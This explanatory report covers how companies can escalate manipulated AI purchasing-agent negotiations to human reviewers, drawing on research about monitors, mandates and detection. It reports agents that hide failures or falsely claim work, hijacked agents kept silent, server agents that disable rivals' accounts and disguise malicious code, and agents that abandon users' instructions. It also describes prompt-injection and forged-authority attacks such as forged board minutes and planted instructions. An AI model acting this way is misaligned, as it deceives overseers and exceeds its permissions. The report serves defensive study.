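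Models are also lenient towards models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' exam answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the exam. The researchers found this bias in all nine judges after allowing for accuracy, and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. These are old models, but the trend suggests that newer ones won't solve the problem simply by being better.

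Under deliberate attack, the record a checker reads may matter more than the model it uses. Zanolini (2026) tested this in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, using an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice and several models that check the payment. Each model sees only one record: the invoice e-mail, the company's own file on the supplier, or the supplier's website. Zanolini used four small models on each record, attacked these twelve checkers with forged records and planted notes, and tracked which ones failed together.

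A forged record could fool the models that read it but almost never fooled others. Across pairs of checkers, failing together had a correlation of about 0.70 with reading the same record and 0.01 with belonging to the same model family. The strongest models did no better against forgery. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra approved a fraudulent payment exactly when the record they read was forged. Three excellent models that all read the forged invoice would therefore give no more protection than one.

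Zanolini proposes approving a payment only when checkers that read at least two different records agree to it, and otherwise sending it to a person. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer. A purchasing department could do this by having one model read the negotiation and another read past invoices or competitors' quotes.

Wu and colleagues tested a checker that had no such second source. They built 102 programming tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command but a safe tool. A model that read the full conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the same model a report of what it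 had done. The model blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions, and harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. With auto mode, which the researchers ran with other companies' models, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval.

A true deadline and a false one can look the same in the transcript. The buyer can't try out a contract in a simulation before signing it, so a checker has to find its evidence elsewhere. If a supplier claims that steel prices have risen, the checker can look them up. But only the supplier knows whether its own price will go up on Friday, and adding more checking models won't reveal that from the transcript. Zanolini's results don't cover such cases, since every payment he tested had a correct answer in the records. A human buyer who knows the supplier's sales manager may still learn something useful, so these cases are the most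 worth her time.

### Keeping people for the largest decisions

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than leave them to the classifier. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so that he can read each review before it goes out.

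Companies can make such a checkpoint compulsory. In Claude Code, a rule that requires a person's approval for a named action applies before the classifier evaluates the action, and the classifier cannot override the rule. The manufacturer could send every contract above $10,000 to its reviewer and leave the rest to an automated check, which would give her time to review the large ones properly.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts the case against constant approval requests but doubts that a better automated check is enough. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on planted instructions. He gives the example of a software package whose setup guide tells the agent to download files with a command that looks like an ordinary setup step but steals data. He does not see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He would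 rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misdirected them.

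## The case for narrow mandates that leave little to escalate

Willison's wish for agents that cannot do much harm has an equivalent in bargaining. The principal decides beforehand what the agent may agree to, has it refuse everything else, and keeps the right to cancel what it signs. The manufacturer's agent might be allowed to order up to a month's supply of valves from approved suppliers, at no more than 3% above the last price. If a supplier's agent says that prices will rise by 12% on Friday and offers a two-year contract today, the purchasing agent doesn't need to work out whether this is true, because it has no authority to sign one. If the claim is false, it might still lead the agent to buy a month's supply too early, but the mandate limits the loss even if nobody notices the lie.

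### Restricting what the agent can do

Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate in open settings, where any counterpart may be adversarial. A company can lock down its agent, or it can give the agent broad powers and rely on shared identity registries and reputation systems to establish which counterparts to trust. Those systems are still largely immature, so locking down the agent is more practical today.

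Locking down an agent starts with its tools. A purchasing agent needs to read catalogues and place orders, but it doesn't need to open suppliers' links or move the conversation to another platform. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* also advises companies to limit what such an agent can access internally. Limiting access protects secrets as well as systems. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyer agents were told not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their offers towards the buyer's budget, and some buyers paid more than the list price. An agent can't reveal a maximum it hasn't been given, so the manufacturer could give it a target price and keep the maximum in separate software that checks each order.

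That check belongs in software anyway, because agents sometimes break limits that exist only as instructions. Buyer agents in the same experiments exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36% to 11.76%, depending on the model. These were older models, and some of the budgets were deliberately too low for any sensible deal. But a payment system that rejects every order above the limit works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

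Reid and colleagues also recommend messages in a fixed format. If a supplier's agent can send only a part number, price, quantity and delivery date, Inject+Voss cannot insert a fake system instruction and Therapist 2.0 cannot build rapport. But if the format includes an expiry date for the offer, the agent could still enter a false deadline, and the two companies may understand a word like "deadline" differently.

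A cap on each order, like an approval threshold, does not stop a series of small bad deals. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent acts and how much it consumes in total. The manufacturer could likewise cap its monthly spending with each supplier.

### Time to cancel

For marketplaces with agreed rules, Reid and colleagues add two safeguards around the point where agents commit to a deal. In the first, both agents state the terms in a fixed format before the deal becomes binding. The manufacturer's software could compare these terms with the current mandate, which would have caught the outdated limit in the server purchase. This check would not catch the false deadline, because the stated terms would be accurate and only the reason for accepting them would be false.

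The second is a cooling-off period, during which a principal can stop a deal before it takes effect. This works well against claims about the near future, which nobody can check when the agent has to decide. If the price of valves doesn't go up on Friday, the manufacturer has good reason to suspect that the supplier's agent misled it, and can still cancel.

Suppose the manufacturer discovers half of its manipulated deals in time to cancel them, at a cost of $500 each. Its average loss on a manipulated deal falls from $8,000 to $4,250. Accepting a flagged exchange without review would then earn about $192 on average, instead of losing $385, so automatic refusal would no longer make sense. Sending the exchange to the reviewer would still be best, but its advantage over the next best choice would fall from $508 to about $431.

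The manufacturer can't impose a cooling-off period by itself. The marketplace or the contract has to provide one, and an honest supplier may charge more for an order that could be cancelled within a week. The period also does little against steering, since a buyer that has slowly learned to overpay will see nothing wrong with the latest deal.

### Bargaining through a delegate

A narrow mandate can also get the principal better terms. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, the buyer can't convince him that he will pay only $16,000. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this gains nothing by pressing the agent, and can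 only take the $16,000 or keep the house.

The tactic fails if the seller can reach someone with the power to concede. Schelling also imagined a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The bet mostly moves the negotiation to another person, which helps the buyer only if that person is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. A reviewer who can raise the purchasing agent's limit is in the same position as the third party, so suppliers who know about her have a reason to pressure her.

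Something similar happened to Claudius, an AI shopkeeper that Anthropic installed in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, Claudius had begun refusing price cuts under the supervision of a second agent, Seymour Cash. A reporter then forged the minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, which accepted it, and everything in the shop became free. A human supervisor might have spotted the forgery. But the reporter had realized that attacking the authority behind the rule was easier than arguing with the agent applying it.

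Letting an agent refer upward also has advantages. A supplier can't rush an agent that has to consult its principal, and the principal may have new information, as the manager did in the server purchase. A company could keep these advantages without losing the one Schelling described by letting managers tighten a mandate at any time but loosen it only between negotiations, say at a monthly review. Suppliers would gain nothing by pressing for an exception, and a manager who found a mistake could still correct it at once.

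Schelling's buyer wants the seller to know his limit, whereas the buyer agents that Zhu and colleagues tested lost money by revealing theirs. This is because Schelling's buyer chose a limit well below what the house was worth to him, while the agents that overpaid often had budgets 20% above the retail price. A principal should therefore disclose a limit only if it would be happy to pay the full amount. The principal also has to make the limit believable, perhaps by publishing its purchasing policy, since any agent can claim to lack authority.

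### Refusing extortion

Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats. Some trucks carried signs saying the driver had no control over the alarm and locks, so a robber had little reason to threaten him.

An agent that cannot change its behaviour is also hard to steer. If a buyer with a fixed limit of $100 had faced the seller that gave parts away and then overcharged, it would have taken the free parts and refused the expensive ones, and the seller would have lost $5,000 worth of parts. The player that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained to shape its opponent likewise depended on an opponent that kept retraining. A fixed rule still has to be a good one, because a player that always cooperates is easy to exploit without any steering.

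Game theorists have studied refusal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortioner uses a strategy that makes its gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other player's. If the extortioner never changes its strategy, the other player earns most by giving in. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, studied the reverse case, where the other player never changes strategy. They found a class of "unbending" rules against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. These rules set a probability of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round, rather than refusing every time.

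The table shows average points per round, calculated from the equations for these strategies. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The unbending player uses a "generous" rule, which ensures that its average falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its opponent's does.

| Extortioner's demand | Other player always cooperates | Other player is unbending |
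|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | Extortioner 3.00, other 3.00 | Extortioner 3.00, other 3.00 |
| Twice the other's gain | Extortioner 3.50, other 2.25 | Extortioner 2.33, other 1.67 |
| Five times the other's gain | Extortioner 3.94, other 1.59 | Extortioner 2.11, other 1.22 |

An extortioner that wants the most points should settle for equal gains against the unbending player. But if the extortioner keeps demanding double, the unbending player earns 1.67 points a round, less than the 2.25 it would have earned by giving in. Refusing is therefore better than giving in only if the counterpart eventually responds to the refusal.

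People often refuse to cooperate with an extortioner even when refusing costs them money. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones, and the generous programs earned over 18% more as a result. A student who cooperated 10% less with the most extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. The experiment shows that refusal hurts extortioners, but it could not test whether refusal changes their behavior because the programs' strategies were fixed.

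Human extortioners can be stubborn too. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which a €10 bonus rewarded players for being more competitive. Extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners fought back. A sales agent whose owner rewards it for beating the other side might behave the same way. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) also found, in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, that extortion readily emerges once one player has more strategic power than the other. The manufacturer can refuse a supplier that has ten competitors, but if only one company makes the valve, refusing could stop the production line.

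### What narrow mandates cost

The most obvious drawback of a narrow mandate is lost business. If steel prices rise and every supplier honestly needs 5% more, an agent with a 3% cap will refuse them all until someone changes the cap. Suppose a mandate reduces the loss on a manipulated deal to $2,000 but rules out 5% of honest deals. The manufacturer would earn $920,500 a day, which is $10,500 more than if its agent accepted every deal, but about $41,700 less than with the detector and the reviewer who catches 80% of manipulated deals. To earn as much as that, the manufacturer would need a mandate that ruled out only about 0.8% of honest deals.

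The comparison changes if manipulators learn to evade the detector. The reviewer would see only false alarms and the manufacturer would earn about $905,000, while its earnings under the narrow mandate would stay the same. A narrow mandate is therefore more attractive to a company that doubts its ability to detect manipulation.

Tight limits can also affect how an agent bargains. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyer agents with small budgets got discounts up to nearly nine percentage points larger, partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to buy at all. Weaker models with small budgets also tended to keep haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, sometimes until the 30-round limit. A mandate should therefore specify when the agent should walk away.

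Another objection is that suppliers can work out the rules. A supplier can find the manufacturer's cap by raising its price until the agent refuses. If the cap is 3% above the last price, each increase raises the next cap, so the supplier can add 3% every month and charge about 43% more after a year without breaking the mandate. Tying the cap to competitors' quotes or a published price index would be safer, because one supplier usually can't change those alone.

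A limit on one term can also shift the losses to another. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius ran a shop in the company's offices. Requiring it to follow fixed procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting, was among the most effective changes. Adding Seymour Cash as its supervisor was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. A purchasing mandate that caps the price of valves therefore also has to cover delivery charges, warranties and minimum orders.

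Finally, nobody can foresee every case. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. A mandate that lists the permitted deals and refuses all others would have blocked the contract even if nobody knew about the law, but it would also block a supplier's offer of a better and cheaper valve under a new part number. The manufacturer could have its agent record refused offers for a human buyer to read once a week. She would lose the offers that had expired by then, but no supplier could use a deadline to hurry her.

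Narrow mandates suit simple, repetitive work. Reid and colleagues give the examples of customer-service portals with standard answers, claims processing and refund disputes. In purchasing, the best candidates are probably standard parts with several suppliers, and rate-card services such as freight. But a factory buying a custom-built machine may not know which terms are acceptable until it has heard what the builders can offer. Its agent needs room to bargain, so the factory's protection depends much more on whether the agent can recognise manipulation.

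## Can an agent tell that it is being manipulated?

A company that gives its agent freedom to bargain needs a way to notice when a counterpart exploits that freedom. It can base the trigger for escalation on the content of the counterpart's messages, departures from normal procedure, the quality of the deals, or a sudden shift in the agent's own position.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
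| Message content | A supplier's message contains an instruction, an unverifiable claim or a deadline | Lies that read like ordinary sales talk |
| Procedure | The supplier sends new bank details or asks to continue by private message | Manipulation that follows the usual steps |
| Payoff | The agent pays more than a benchmark price | Losses smaller than the normal variation in prices |
| The agent's own state | The agent refuses five times and then agrees | Slow drift, and an agent that believes the first lie it reads |

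Some of these checks need only the current conversation. Others need records of hundreds of deals, so separate software has to run those checks, and the escalation may come long after the first bad deal.

### Instructions, claims and deadlines

Detection of planted instructions depends heavily on their wording, even though they ought to be the easiest content to catch. In *DIBench* (2026), an attacker inserts text into the screens of a shopping app that an AI agent is operating. Across four agents, a Qwen vision model detected at most 9.3% of the attacks that used a plain instruction, but between 53% and 69% of those that told the agent to ignore what came before. The request in Inject+Voss looked like a system instruction, which may have made it easier to detect. A supplier's agent that politely asked for the same three offers would probably be harder to catch.

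Looking inside the model only partly solves this. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes with standard training also flag harmless notices in the same format as an attack. Retraining them on matched harmless examples greatly reduced these false alarms, but the retrained probes missed more attacks in new applications, especially attacks in plain text.

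Deception is harder still to detect, because a seller can mislead an agent with a true statement. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) added one true line to a product listing, saying the product did not contain "blizyester", an invented substance. The agent is meant to look the word up, find planted web pages linking it to dementia, and mark down every competing product that lacks the same assurance. The researchers tested this on lists of seven beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes, and supplied the search result themselves. With the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra line helped the listing into the top two in most categories. With GPT-5.4 and the Grok models, it usually made no difference or backfired.

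When the researchers asked directly whether the substance was real, most models identified it as fake almost every time, but the same models almost never flagged the manipulation while ranking products. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged it in at most 10% of cases, and in one explanation it called the planted page fabricated but still promoted the product.

This suggests an easy improvement, which is to ask the agent directly about each unfamiliar claim and have it answer before it commits. But the question works well only for things old enough to be in the model's training data. Davidson and colleagues also mixed invented terms with real ones that had appeared since February 2026. The models' scores for telling them apart ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To a model, a genuine new safety standard for valves would therefore look much like an invented one.

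An agent can detect manipulation better when it has several sources to compare. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the agent to expect lies. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A purchasing agent could similarly compare four suppliers' descriptions of the steel market, but it couldn't check one supplier's claim about its own future price this way, because no other supplier's report can contradict it.

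A deadline alone is a poor reason to escalate. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) warns that a counterpart can create false urgency to win concessions, but quotes from honest counterparts usually expire too. An agent that escalated every deadline would send the reviewer much of its routine work.

### Familiar tactics and absurd ones

*Magentic Marketplace* compared several kinds of sales pressure in simulated markets for restaurant meals and contractors' services. Besides the fake awards and popularity, some businesses warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others planted instructions, the strongest of which claimed an emergency. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any tactic. GPT-4o and the two smaller models that had overpaid for fake credentials often sent every payment to the manipulator when it used planted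 instructions.

People had thought of these tactics. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues used a language model to generate stranger ones, about 12 bargaining strategies from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles. In one strategy, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claimed that its "wallet algorithm" was mathematically unable to pay more than $3. In another, the buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that supposedly capped the price of a coffee bean at $2.

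A GPT-5 buyer then used the strategies to haggle over coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 each to the buyer, so any price below $4 was a loss for the seller. A GPT-5 seller never sold at a loss in 1,000 negotiations without the strategies. When the buyer used them, GPT-5 did so in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

Models generally handled familiar pressure well and sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the absurd arguments worked because safety training contains little like them, so a helpful model goes along with them. A human buyer would immediately dismiss the wallet story, but she will see it only if the agent finds it odd enough to escalate.

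The rates for the stronger models are low. If all ten of the manufacturer's daily manipulators used such arguments against an agent as robust as GPT-5, one would succeed about every 20 days. But these rates include only outright losses. A seller that drops its price from $7 to $4.10 because of a fictitious treaty has given up nearly all its profit, yet the deal would still count in the study as good for both sides.

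Planted instructions can also leave few traces once they have worked. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) explains how Inject+Voss did so well in the negotiation competition. Once its planted request had led a counterpart to list its offers, Inject+Voss knew what terms it could get. Whenever the counterpart proposed something worse, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", and the counterpart reconsidered. Everything after the first request looked like ordinary haggling, so a detector that missed that request would have found little to flag later. The competition took place in February 2025 (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*), so newer models may resist this attack better.

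### Why signals built for human customers fail

Customer-service software often hands a conversation to a person when the customer sounds angry or repeats a question, or when the service agent's confidence drops. Pan argues in *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots* that these signals fail when the customer is an AI. It stays polite however badly the conversation goes, and it rephrases its request each time, so software that counts repeated questions finds none. The service agent's confidence stays high because both sides produce fluent, plausible replies. Pan gives no measurements, but describes two agents going back and forth eleven times about an invoice without either company noticing that the agents had settled nothing.

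In the negotiation competition, warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude, and reached deals more often than cold ones. A manipulator therefore has good reason to be pleasant, and an escalation trigger based on hostility would mostly flag blunt but honest bargainers.

Pan would instead count turns and check whether the range of proposed solutions is narrowing. These measures detect a stalled conversation, which is useful in a dispute over a refund, but they do little against a manipulator that wants the agent to agree quickly.

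The agent's opinion of its counterpart may be a better signal. Agents in the competition rated each other after every negotiation, and Vaccaro and colleagues report that Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. Its victims had given away their offers but still rated it poorly. A company could ask its agent for such a rating just before signing. But a low score could also mean that the counterpart had bargained hard, and a charming manipulator might score well.

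### New bank details and other breaks in procedure

Some triggers for escalation don't require anyone to judge whether a message is true. If a supplier's agent sends new bank details, software can compare them with the details on file. If the supplier's agent asks to continue on a private messaging service, the request is itself the trigger. Such rules work even when the agent receiving the messages believes everything it is told, as long as separate software applies them.

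Pan recommends a similar check on authority. A customer's agent should have to prove that the customer authorised it and what it is authorised to do. It should also need fresh authorisation when it moves from asking about an invoice to accepting a settlement, because a false claim of authority becomes expensive at that point.

Honest suppliers also change banks, but not often, and a buyer can confirm the change by phoning a number she already has. False alarms should therefore be fairly rare and easy to resolve. However, much manipulation in bargaining follows the normal procedure, so this check would miss it. A supplier can invent a deadline, or steer a learning agent for months, while sending every message through the right channel and every invoice from the right account.

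### Deals worse than a benchmark

A manipulator usually wants a deal that is worse for the principal, whatever it says, so a company could check the deals instead of the messages. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) offers a way to score deals. In its shopping test, the buyer and seller each have a private price limit, and the buyer's agent's score is the share of the gap between those limits that it captures. If the seller would accept $80 and the buyer would pay $100, a price of $85 scores 0.75.

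All four models Microsoft Research tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored close to zero against ordinary sellers. They nearly always closed the deal, but at close to the most their users would pay. Explicit instructions to push for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12. When the sellers were manipulative, the scores of agents that agreed to deal with them hardly changed, because they were already near zero. A trigger based on an agent's payoff therefore can't detect manipulation if the agent gets almost no payoff from honest counterparts.

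The signal was clearer in meeting scheduling. The agents did better there against ordinary counterparts and substantially worse against manipulative ones, so a company watching the scores could have noticed the drop. Except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models rarely refused to deal with manipulative counterparts.

Real companies don't know the other side's limit, so they have to compare prices with past deals or competing quotes. Agents are not always good at collecting those quotes. In *Magentic Marketplace*, every model chose the first proposal it received in 60% to 100% of cases. Agents also make bad deals without being manipulated. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, some seller agents accepted less than the wholesale price, although nobody had told the buyers to deceive them.

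Normal variation in prices hides small losses. Suppose a supplier's agent gets the manufacturer to pay 2% too much on every order, while honest prices vary around the benchmark with a standard deviation of 10%. A single deal provides almost no evidence of this, but averaging over *n* deals shrinks the random variation to 10%/√*n*, so the overpayment eventually becomes detectable.

To limit false alarms to 5%, the manufacturer should react only when the average is at least 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations above the benchmark. For a 90% chance of crossing that line, the true overpayment must lie another 1.282 above it, or 2.927 in all. Setting 2% equal to 2.927 × 10%/√*n* gives

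*n* = (2.927 × 10 ÷ 2)² ≈ 214 deals

At one order a week, that takes about four years. If each order should cost $10,000, the manufacturer will have overpaid about $43,000 by then.

| Overpayment | Deals needed if prices vary by 10% | Deals needed if prices vary by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 856 | 214 |
| 2% | 214 | 54 |
| 5% | 34 | 9 |

A better benchmark helps a lot. If adjusting for the price of steel halves the unexplained variation, the manufacturer needs only a quarter as many deals.

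Pooling the deals from all suppliers helps surprisingly little. The manufacturer makes 1,000 deals a day, but if only 1% are manipulative, a 2% overpayment on those raises its average price by 0.02%. Detecting that would take about 2.1 million deals, or nearly six years. Testing each supplier separately is faster for suppliers with many orders, but it produces more false alarms. With 200 honest suppliers and a 5% false-alarm rate, each round of testing would flag about ten of them.

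Steering can completely defeat a trigger based on the long-run average price. The seller described earlier gave away 50 parts worth $100 each and then charged $150 each for the next 100. The average price over all 150 rounds is exactly $100, and until then it is lower, so a trigger set above $100 never fires. A trigger based on the last ten deals would fire after seven expensive ones. But ten deals are far too few to reveal a steady 2% loss, so the manufacturer needs both tests.

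### The payoff signature of extortion

Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is easier to detect. William Press and Freeman Dyson described the strategy in 2012 in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Their extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous round. The figures below use the same payoffs as the earlier games against the unbending player.

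One version demands three times the other player's gain. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the other player defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after both defected.

The victim's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the victim averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91 points. The extortioner gets 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 3.73. Mutual defection would have given each player 1 point, so the victim gains 0.91 over that and the extortioner gains 2.73, three times as much.

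The same ratio appears whatever the victim does, as these long-run averages show:

| How often the victim cooperates | Victim's points | Extortioner's points | Victim's gain over 1 | Extortioner's gain over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A suspicious player could therefore vary its own behaviour and check whether the ratio stays at three. If the other player were simply copying its last move, both would earn about the same however the suspicious player behaved.

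This test is hard to use in real bargaining. The victim must know the extortioner's payoff, and a buyer seldom knows how much a supplier gains from a sale. It must also know what each side would get if cooperation broke down, which in trade depends on their other options. The victim loses points by experimenting, 0.39 a round in the table if it cooperates only half the time. The extortioner also has to stick to its rule long enough for the averages to settle, but a learning-aware counterpart may keep changing its strategy.

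Without that experiment, an unequal split is weak evidence, because the shopping agents in *SocialReasoning-Bench* gave almost the whole gain to ordinary sellers that were not extorting them.

### When the agent's own position shifts

When an agent refuses a request five times and then agrees, it has either learned something new or given in. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested whether software could detect when an agent was about to give in. One agent held a secret, such as an access token or a reserve price, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent kept asking for it, for up to 20 rounds. In one run, the first agent refused four times, then posted the token when the second agent described the request as a routine handoff.

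A probe read the internal activity of the open model Qwen3-32B just before each reply or action. It caught 82% of the leaks and flagged 5.5% of the steps in runs where the agent never gave in. A general-purpose monitor that read the conversation caught 26% with a similar false-flag rate. Only 24% of the probe's flags marked real leaks, even though the agent was under pressure in every run. Precision would probably be lower for a purchasing agent whose counterparts are mostly honest.

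The probe's warning comes only at the last moment, though still early enough to hold the reply and ask a person. One step earlier, the probe was much less accurate, and it could hardly predict whether a run would eventually end in a leak. Stopping the agent at every flag would also have interrupted 59% of the runs in which it did not leak the secret. The probe also fired almost every time the agent shared the secret straight after reading it, even when the rules allowed sharing.

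Most companies can't read the internal activity of the commercial models they use, but a simple text classifier did almost as well once Raghav trained it on the same examples, so most of the benefit came from the training. However, all six scenarios followed one template, and real negotiations are more varied.

When agents bargain over price, software can monitor their offers. If an agent raises its bid by $1 a round and then jumps by $15 after a message that contains no new terms, the message is worth checking. This method would miss an agent that believes a false deadline from the start, because that agent never takes a firm position to abandon.

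Asking the agent why it changed its position is less reliable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' views of who was responsible for a joint decision had little to do with how they had compromised. In the product-ranking study by Davidson and colleagues, about 30% of the explanations that mentioned the invented concept contradicted what had happened to the listing's rank.

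### Resisting without reporting

An agent can resist manipulation without telling anyone. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tests for this with planted instructions in 252 scenarios. It records whether an agent follows or ignores the instruction, and marks the cases in which the agent ignores it without telling the user. Most tests of manipulation don't check whether the agent reports it. *SocialReasoning-Bench*, for example, records whether an agent refuses to deal with a manipulative counterpart, but not whether it warns its principal.

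An attacker can keep trying if the agent doesn't report its attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a rate of 0.5%, a supplier that made 100 independent attempts without being reported would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

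In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it. In one example, a user asked for urgent e-mails, and the agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The attackers were trying to keep the agent silent, so the results don't show how often a hijacked agent would keep quiet without being told to. The attackers also knew more about the agent's conversation than real attackers usually would.

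Some agents hide problems even when nobody attacks them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) disrupted the working environment of 11 agents and found that all of them were prone to hiding failures or claiming work they had not done. An agent that hides a broken tool might also hide that a supplier had talked it into a bad contract, though the study didn't test this. Having the detector alert the reviewer directly is safer than letting the agent decide whether to report.

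### Agents that suspect each other wrongly

Agents can also see hostility where there is none. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and told each to rewrite a program there in a different language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. The interference was real, but it began because the agents had conflicting instructions.

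Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all.

Anthropic reports that in many of the truces, agents apologised, cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, though it doesn't say how many did so. In its account, the agents asked after they had understood the conflict, and by then they had already done the damage. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for a contest that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

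These agents had administrator access to a shared server, which trading partners don't have. A purchasing agent can't lock a supplier out, but it could break off a good relationship or fill the reviewer's queue with false alarms.

Making agents more suspicious in general would cause other problems. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%. Agents that distrusted every claim they couldn't confirm would probably do even worse.

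The agents on the server were wrong about sabotage, but they would have been right to escalate as soon as they suspected it. A person with authority over the project could have ended the dispute in minutes by picking one language. But she would have needed to know about all three sets of instructions, and an agent that reported only an attack on its work would not have told her about them.

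## Can a handoff give the reviewer what the decision needs?

A reviewer often learns about a negotiation only when the agent pauses it. She may have a few minutes to understand an exchange that has gone on for days, and the counterpart wrote much of what she will read. How well she decides therefore depends partly on what the agent sends her. The agent then has to carry out her decision rather than an impostor's.

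### One escalation from start to finish

Suppose the manufacturer will need 1,000 valves over the next year and last paid $75 each. On Wednesday, the supplier's agent says the price will rise by 12% on Friday, to $84. It offers a contract for all 1,000 valves at $83 each if the purchasing agent signs by 5 p.m. By signing, the manufacturer saves $1,000 if the price does rise, but overpays by $8,000 if it stays at $75.

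The detector flags the offer at 2 p.m. The first step is to stop the agent from signing. The best place to do this is the harness, which Reid and colleagues describe as the software that turns a model's output into actions. A block there holds even if the supplier's next message convinces the agent to sign. The harness then saves the exact terms, the conversation, the agent's current mandate and anything the agent has already promised.

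Next, the harness picks a reviewer from the company's own directory, in this case the buyer responsible for valves, or her deputy if she is away. It shouldn't take a name or address from the conversation, because the supplier's agent could have planted it there. The buyer opens the case by logging in to the company's purchasing system, which confirms her identity and shows her that the request is genuine.

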